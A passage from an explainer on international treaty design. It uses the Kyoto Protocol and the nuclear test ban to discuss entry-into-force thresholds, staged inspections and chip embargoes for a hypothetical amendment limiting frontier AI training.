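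Treaties have been delayed before because their entry into force depended on particular states. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases needed ratification by industrialised states responsible for 55 per cent of that group's emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, rejected it in 2001, so the rest could reach 55 per cent only with Russia, which had about 17 per cent. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and has still not entered into force thirty years after its adoption.

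Computing capacity would also be harder to count than emissions or states. Each country's share would change within months as companies built new data centres. A government that wanted a veto might overstate its capacity, and one that wanted to avoid attention might understate it. The drafters would have to use the shares from a particular date, or name the host states, and accept that either would become outdated.

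A less rigid rule could bring the amendment into force in two stages. Once twenty states had accepted it, the parties would have to register large data centres, report big training runs and admit inspectors. The limits on training would begin only once the accepting states hosted 75 per cent of frontier computing. A and B could still block the limits, but they could not prevent the other states from setting up the registration, reporting and inspections that the limits would need.

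The seventy might also have influence beyond their 20 per cent share. If they included the countries that make the most advanced chips or the machines for producing them, they could refuse to sell to states that had not accepted the amendment. A and B could keep using the chips they already had, but would have to decide whether staying outside was worth falling behind as those chips aged. The embargo would be expensive for the exporters, however, because in this example A and B are their largest customers.
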